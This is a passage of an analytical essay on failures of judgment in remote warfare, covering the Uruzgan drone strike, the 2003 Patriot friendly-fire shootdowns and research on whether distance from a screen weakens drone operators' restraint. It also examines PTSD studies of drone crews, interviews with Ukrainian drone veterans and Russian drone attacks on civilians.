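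Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, called the drone crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). He also blamed the command posts for not giving the ground commander evidence that the vehicles were no threat. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) lists reprimands for four officers and admonishments for two more.

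The mistake at Uruzgan was therefore mainly a misreading of the video, made worse by the intercepted calls and poor communication. The sensors correctly detected the people, vehicles and movements, but those interpreting the video mistook warm spots for guns and a turn to the west for an attack. McHale also wanted the military to stop using the term "military-age male" because it implied that every man was a combatant.

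### The Patriot shootdowns

In the Patriot shootdowns, the computer misclassified aircraft and people then failed to question the classification. Patriot's radar tracks objects in the air, and its computer classifies them by their flight and other characteristics. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to authorise each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it.

A Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado early on 23 March 2003, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

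The British inquiry gives a clear sequence for the Tornado in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). There are two conflicting accounts of the F/A-18. One is US Central Command's summary, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). The other comes from John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades and studied the shootdowns for the Army. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, gives a different cause for the false track and a different order:

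| | Tornado | F/A-18, Central Command | F/A-18, Hawley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensed | A descending aircraft that did not answer an identification signal | The aircraft | Electromagnetic interference |
| Displayed | The symbol for a radar-seeking missile, heading for the battery | A track that two batteries and a command centre took for a missile | A ballistic missile that did not exist |
| Inferred | The battery was under attack | All three had detected the same hostile missile | The launchers should be ready |
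| Said or done | The crew fired in self-defence | The command centre ordered two launches | An officer ordered the launchers "to ready", and the system fired automatically |

The Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power without warning its crew. The computer's criteria for identifying a radar-seeking missile were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. As the Tornado descended towards its base, its flight met these criteria.

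The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. Their training taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and did not focus on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have shown them that the Tornado was friendly.

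Automation bias only partly describes this case, because the Patriot crew had little evidence against the classification and believed they were the target. Much of the responsibility for not questioning the classification lies with the people who set the criteria, wrote the rules and trained the crew.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders put the launchers on standby so that somebody would take a second look before firing. According to Hawley, this precaution helped cause the second accident. The officer wanted only to prepare for a launch, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so making a launcher ready allowed it to fire. The missile then searched for a target with its own seeker and found the F/A-18. If so, this was a mode error, and nobody knowingly decided to shoot at an aircraft.

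Unlike Central Command's account, Hawley's explains how an aircraft came to look like a much faster missile. In Central Command's account, a person ordered the launch, and agreement between the batteries made everyone more confident. If each battery wrongly reports a missile once in 100 reports and the errors are independent, both will be wrong once in 10,000. But if the same aircraft or the same interference misleads both, the second report adds almost no evidence.

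Two of Patriot's 11 engagements in the war (18%) were against friendly aircraft, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. The 18% is a share of engagements, not of all the aircraft Patriot tracked. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, concluded that the operating protocol had been "largely automatic", as quoted by MIT Technology Review.

The operators' training had also focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) concluded that some of the skills they needed to track other air traffic had "atrophied". After the war, the Army added similar incidents to its training and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. Hawley reported in 2017 that such errors still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow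 the script.

In a comparable accident involving another system, a US Navy ship shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea in December 2024 after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly-Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI Systems*. Both pilots survived.

With more time, the air defence crew would probably not have shot down the Tornado. In Uruzgan, people had hours, and many used them to find more support for what they already believed. An air defence crew needs a quick way to see why the computer has classified a track as a missile and what evidence would contradict that. A drone crew needs someone with the authority to argue for the innocent explanation and a direct line to whoever orders the strike.

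### The claim that distance detaches

The argument that remote fighting weakens restraint has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Fighting through a screen makes the scene feel unreal.
2. People to whom a scene feels unreal restrain themselves less.
3. Remote fighting therefore weakens restraint.

In 2010 Philip Alston, then the United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, warned that drone operators might develop a "PlayStation" mentality to killing. The French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou acknowledged in *A Theory of the Drone* (2013) that drone crews can watch people closely, but argued that the equipment filters what they perceive. They see enough of a person to aim but usually cannot make out a face, and the victim cannot see them at all. Chamayou thought this one-sidedness makes violence easier, and he doubted press reports that killing by drone commonly traumatised crews.

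He drew on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, in which an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. When the victim was in another room, out of sight, 65% of participants went on to the strongest shock. The share fell to 40% when the victim was in the same room, and to 30% when participants had to hold the victim's hand on a metal plate.

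These results are good evidence that distance from a victim can weaken restraint. They do not show that a sense of unreality is the reason, because most participants thought the shocks were real and many were visibly distressed. In another of Milgram's variations, the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone, and only about a fifth of participants gave the strongest shock. Participants were therefore influenced by their distance from the experimenter as well as from the victim.

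In his 2011 article *From a View to a Kill*, Derek Gregory argued that the technology brings drone crews unusually close, but mainly to their own side. A crew in Nevada talks by radio to soldiers who may be about to come under fire, while the Afghans on the screen remain strangers whom the crew sees but does not hear.

The Uruzgan transcripts support him. The pilot told investigators that treating the convoy's turn as a possible attack was "the most conservative call", because it kept the soldiers safe. He seemed to see the battle as real and to feel the danger to the soldiers keenly, but he gave much less weight to the danger to the travellers.

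The crew's language also gives some support to Chamayou. They spoke of a "sweet target" and joked about the wounded before they realised the survivors included women and children. Such talk shows indifference or hostility, but soldiers who fight face to face can talk the same way.

Distance alone cannot explain who was cautious that morning. The screeners in Florida and the crew in Nevada were on another continent, yet the screeners reported children and the crew doubted the reports. The lawyer in Kandahar and the colonel at Bagram watched the same video and reached opposite conclusions. The man who ordered the strike was closer to the convoy than any of them but had never seen it.

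### Distress among American drone crews

If killing people on a screen distresses drone operators, the scene probably feels real to them. In a survey of 1,084 US Air Force drone operators published in 2014, Wayne Chappelle and colleagues found that 4.3% reported symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder, lower than the 10–18% they cited for military personnel returning from deployment. In a 2013 study, Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared the medical records of 709 drone pilots with those of 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft. They found no significant difference in rates of mental health diagnoses and counselling after adjusting for age, experience and earlier problems.

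Both sides of the debate can find support in these figures. The lower rate of trauma among drone crews than among returning soldiers fits the idea of detachment, but the soldiers may also have been shot at or bombed, and the drone crews had not. The similar rates among pilots of crewed aircraft suggest that flying from a distance offers no special protection, though many of those pilots also release weapons from far away.

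Drone operators may also hide their symptoms. Fewer than 1% had a diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder in their medical records, though 4.3% reported symptoms in the survey. Pilots have reason to worry that a diagnosis could end their flying careers.

Other research has found emotional strain that would be surprising in detached operators. *UAV Operators' Return to Civilian Life* (Skorokhod, Zlobina and Kudelia, 2026) reviews studies in which operators came to feel empathy for people they had watched for a long time. Some suffered moral injury, which is distress at having done or witnessed something that violates one's own values. Killing from a safe place and then going home at the end of a shift could make this distress worse.

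This is evidence that the scene can feel real to some crews, but it is little evidence for or against the second premise, because a pilot's distress, or lack of it, may not reflect their willingness to carry out strikes.

### Ukrainian pilots close to the front

Skorokhod and colleagues expected that working through screens and video goggles might alter Ukrainian drone operators' sense of reality. Between March and May 2026, they interviewed 39 veterans who had returned to civilian life within the previous two years. Twenty-seven had fought before working with drones, and the other 12 had not.

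The interviews did not support this expectation. The veterans generally said they had remained aware of the reality of combat and their own part in it, and some attributed this to radio contact with the infantry. One man said flying a drone did not feel like a different reality, because he took off from his own position and crossed familiar houses, ravines and rivers before he reached the enemy. He felt as though he had wings instead of legs, much as some bomb-disposal operators felt that a robot was part of them.

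Some of the veterans had nevertheless treated combat as a game. The researchers interpret this as a psychological defence, along with emotional numbing and dehumanising the enemy. If they are right, the first premise is wrong about these operators, who made the fighting seem unreal because its reality was hard to bear, not because they saw it on a screen. A screen may still make this defence easier, and the defence could weaken restraint whatever its cause.

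Most of the operators did not regard striking the enemy as traumatic, according to a short overview with the same title by Veteran Hub, the support organisation that ran the study. They saw this as saving their comrades' lives. Some found it harder to watch a battle during a reconnaissance or support mission, when they could not intervene. This resembles the closeness to one's own side that Gregory described.

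The overview's statement that screen work does not affect operators' perception of reality is too strong for the evidence. The sample was small and not random, and people who had felt detached may have been less willing to volunteer or to admit it. The study also had no comparison group of infantry veterans, and it relied on what participants remembered after leaving the service.

The results do not transfer easily to crews in Nevada either. Ukrainian drone operators, like the soldiers who steer ground robots, often work within range of enemy weapons, and are defending their own country. An American operator who drives home after a shift has fewer reminders that the people on the screen are real.

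### A clear view without restraint

A first-person-view drone shows its pilot the target until the moment of impact, yet pilots still use these drones to attack civilians. This suggests that detachment is not the main reason for such attacks. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, recorded 117 Russian attacks on civilian targets with these drones between August and December 2025. Most of the targets were vehicles on roads, including cars, buses and motorcycles, and others were homes, ambulances and people on foot.

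The group used only statements by Ukrainian officials that specified this type of drone and a civilian target, and it does not claim the collection is complete. The collection includes just one attack in Kherson region, where there is substantial evidence of many more. The count therefore shows that the attacks were widespread along the front, but not how common they were.

Misidentification is a poor explanation for the overall pattern of attacks, although a pilot could have mistaken some of the cars for military transport because Ukrainian soldiers use the same roads. In October 2025 a United Nations commission of inquiry concluded that Russian short-range drone attacks were part of a coordinated policy to drive people from their homes and amounted to crimes against humanity. One Russian drone unit warned residents that it considered any vehicle near the front a legitimate target.

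Ukraine also uses such drones in very large numbers. But according to United Nations figures cited by the Institute for the Study of War, 95% of the civilian harm from drones in January 2025 occurred in territory held by Ukraine. Investigators have less access to territory held by Russia, so the true share may be lower. Even so, the screens are similar on both sides, so they cannot explain such a large difference. Orders, military culture and the likelihood of punishment are better explanations.

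These attacks show that people can attack civilians whom they see clearly. One Russian military blogger posted a video of a drone attack on a civilian in Kherson region and boasted that the victim had taken 15 minutes to bleed to death, so he recognised that the suffering was real. The attacks do not disprove the second premise, however, because nobody has measured how real the scenes felt to the Russian pilots.
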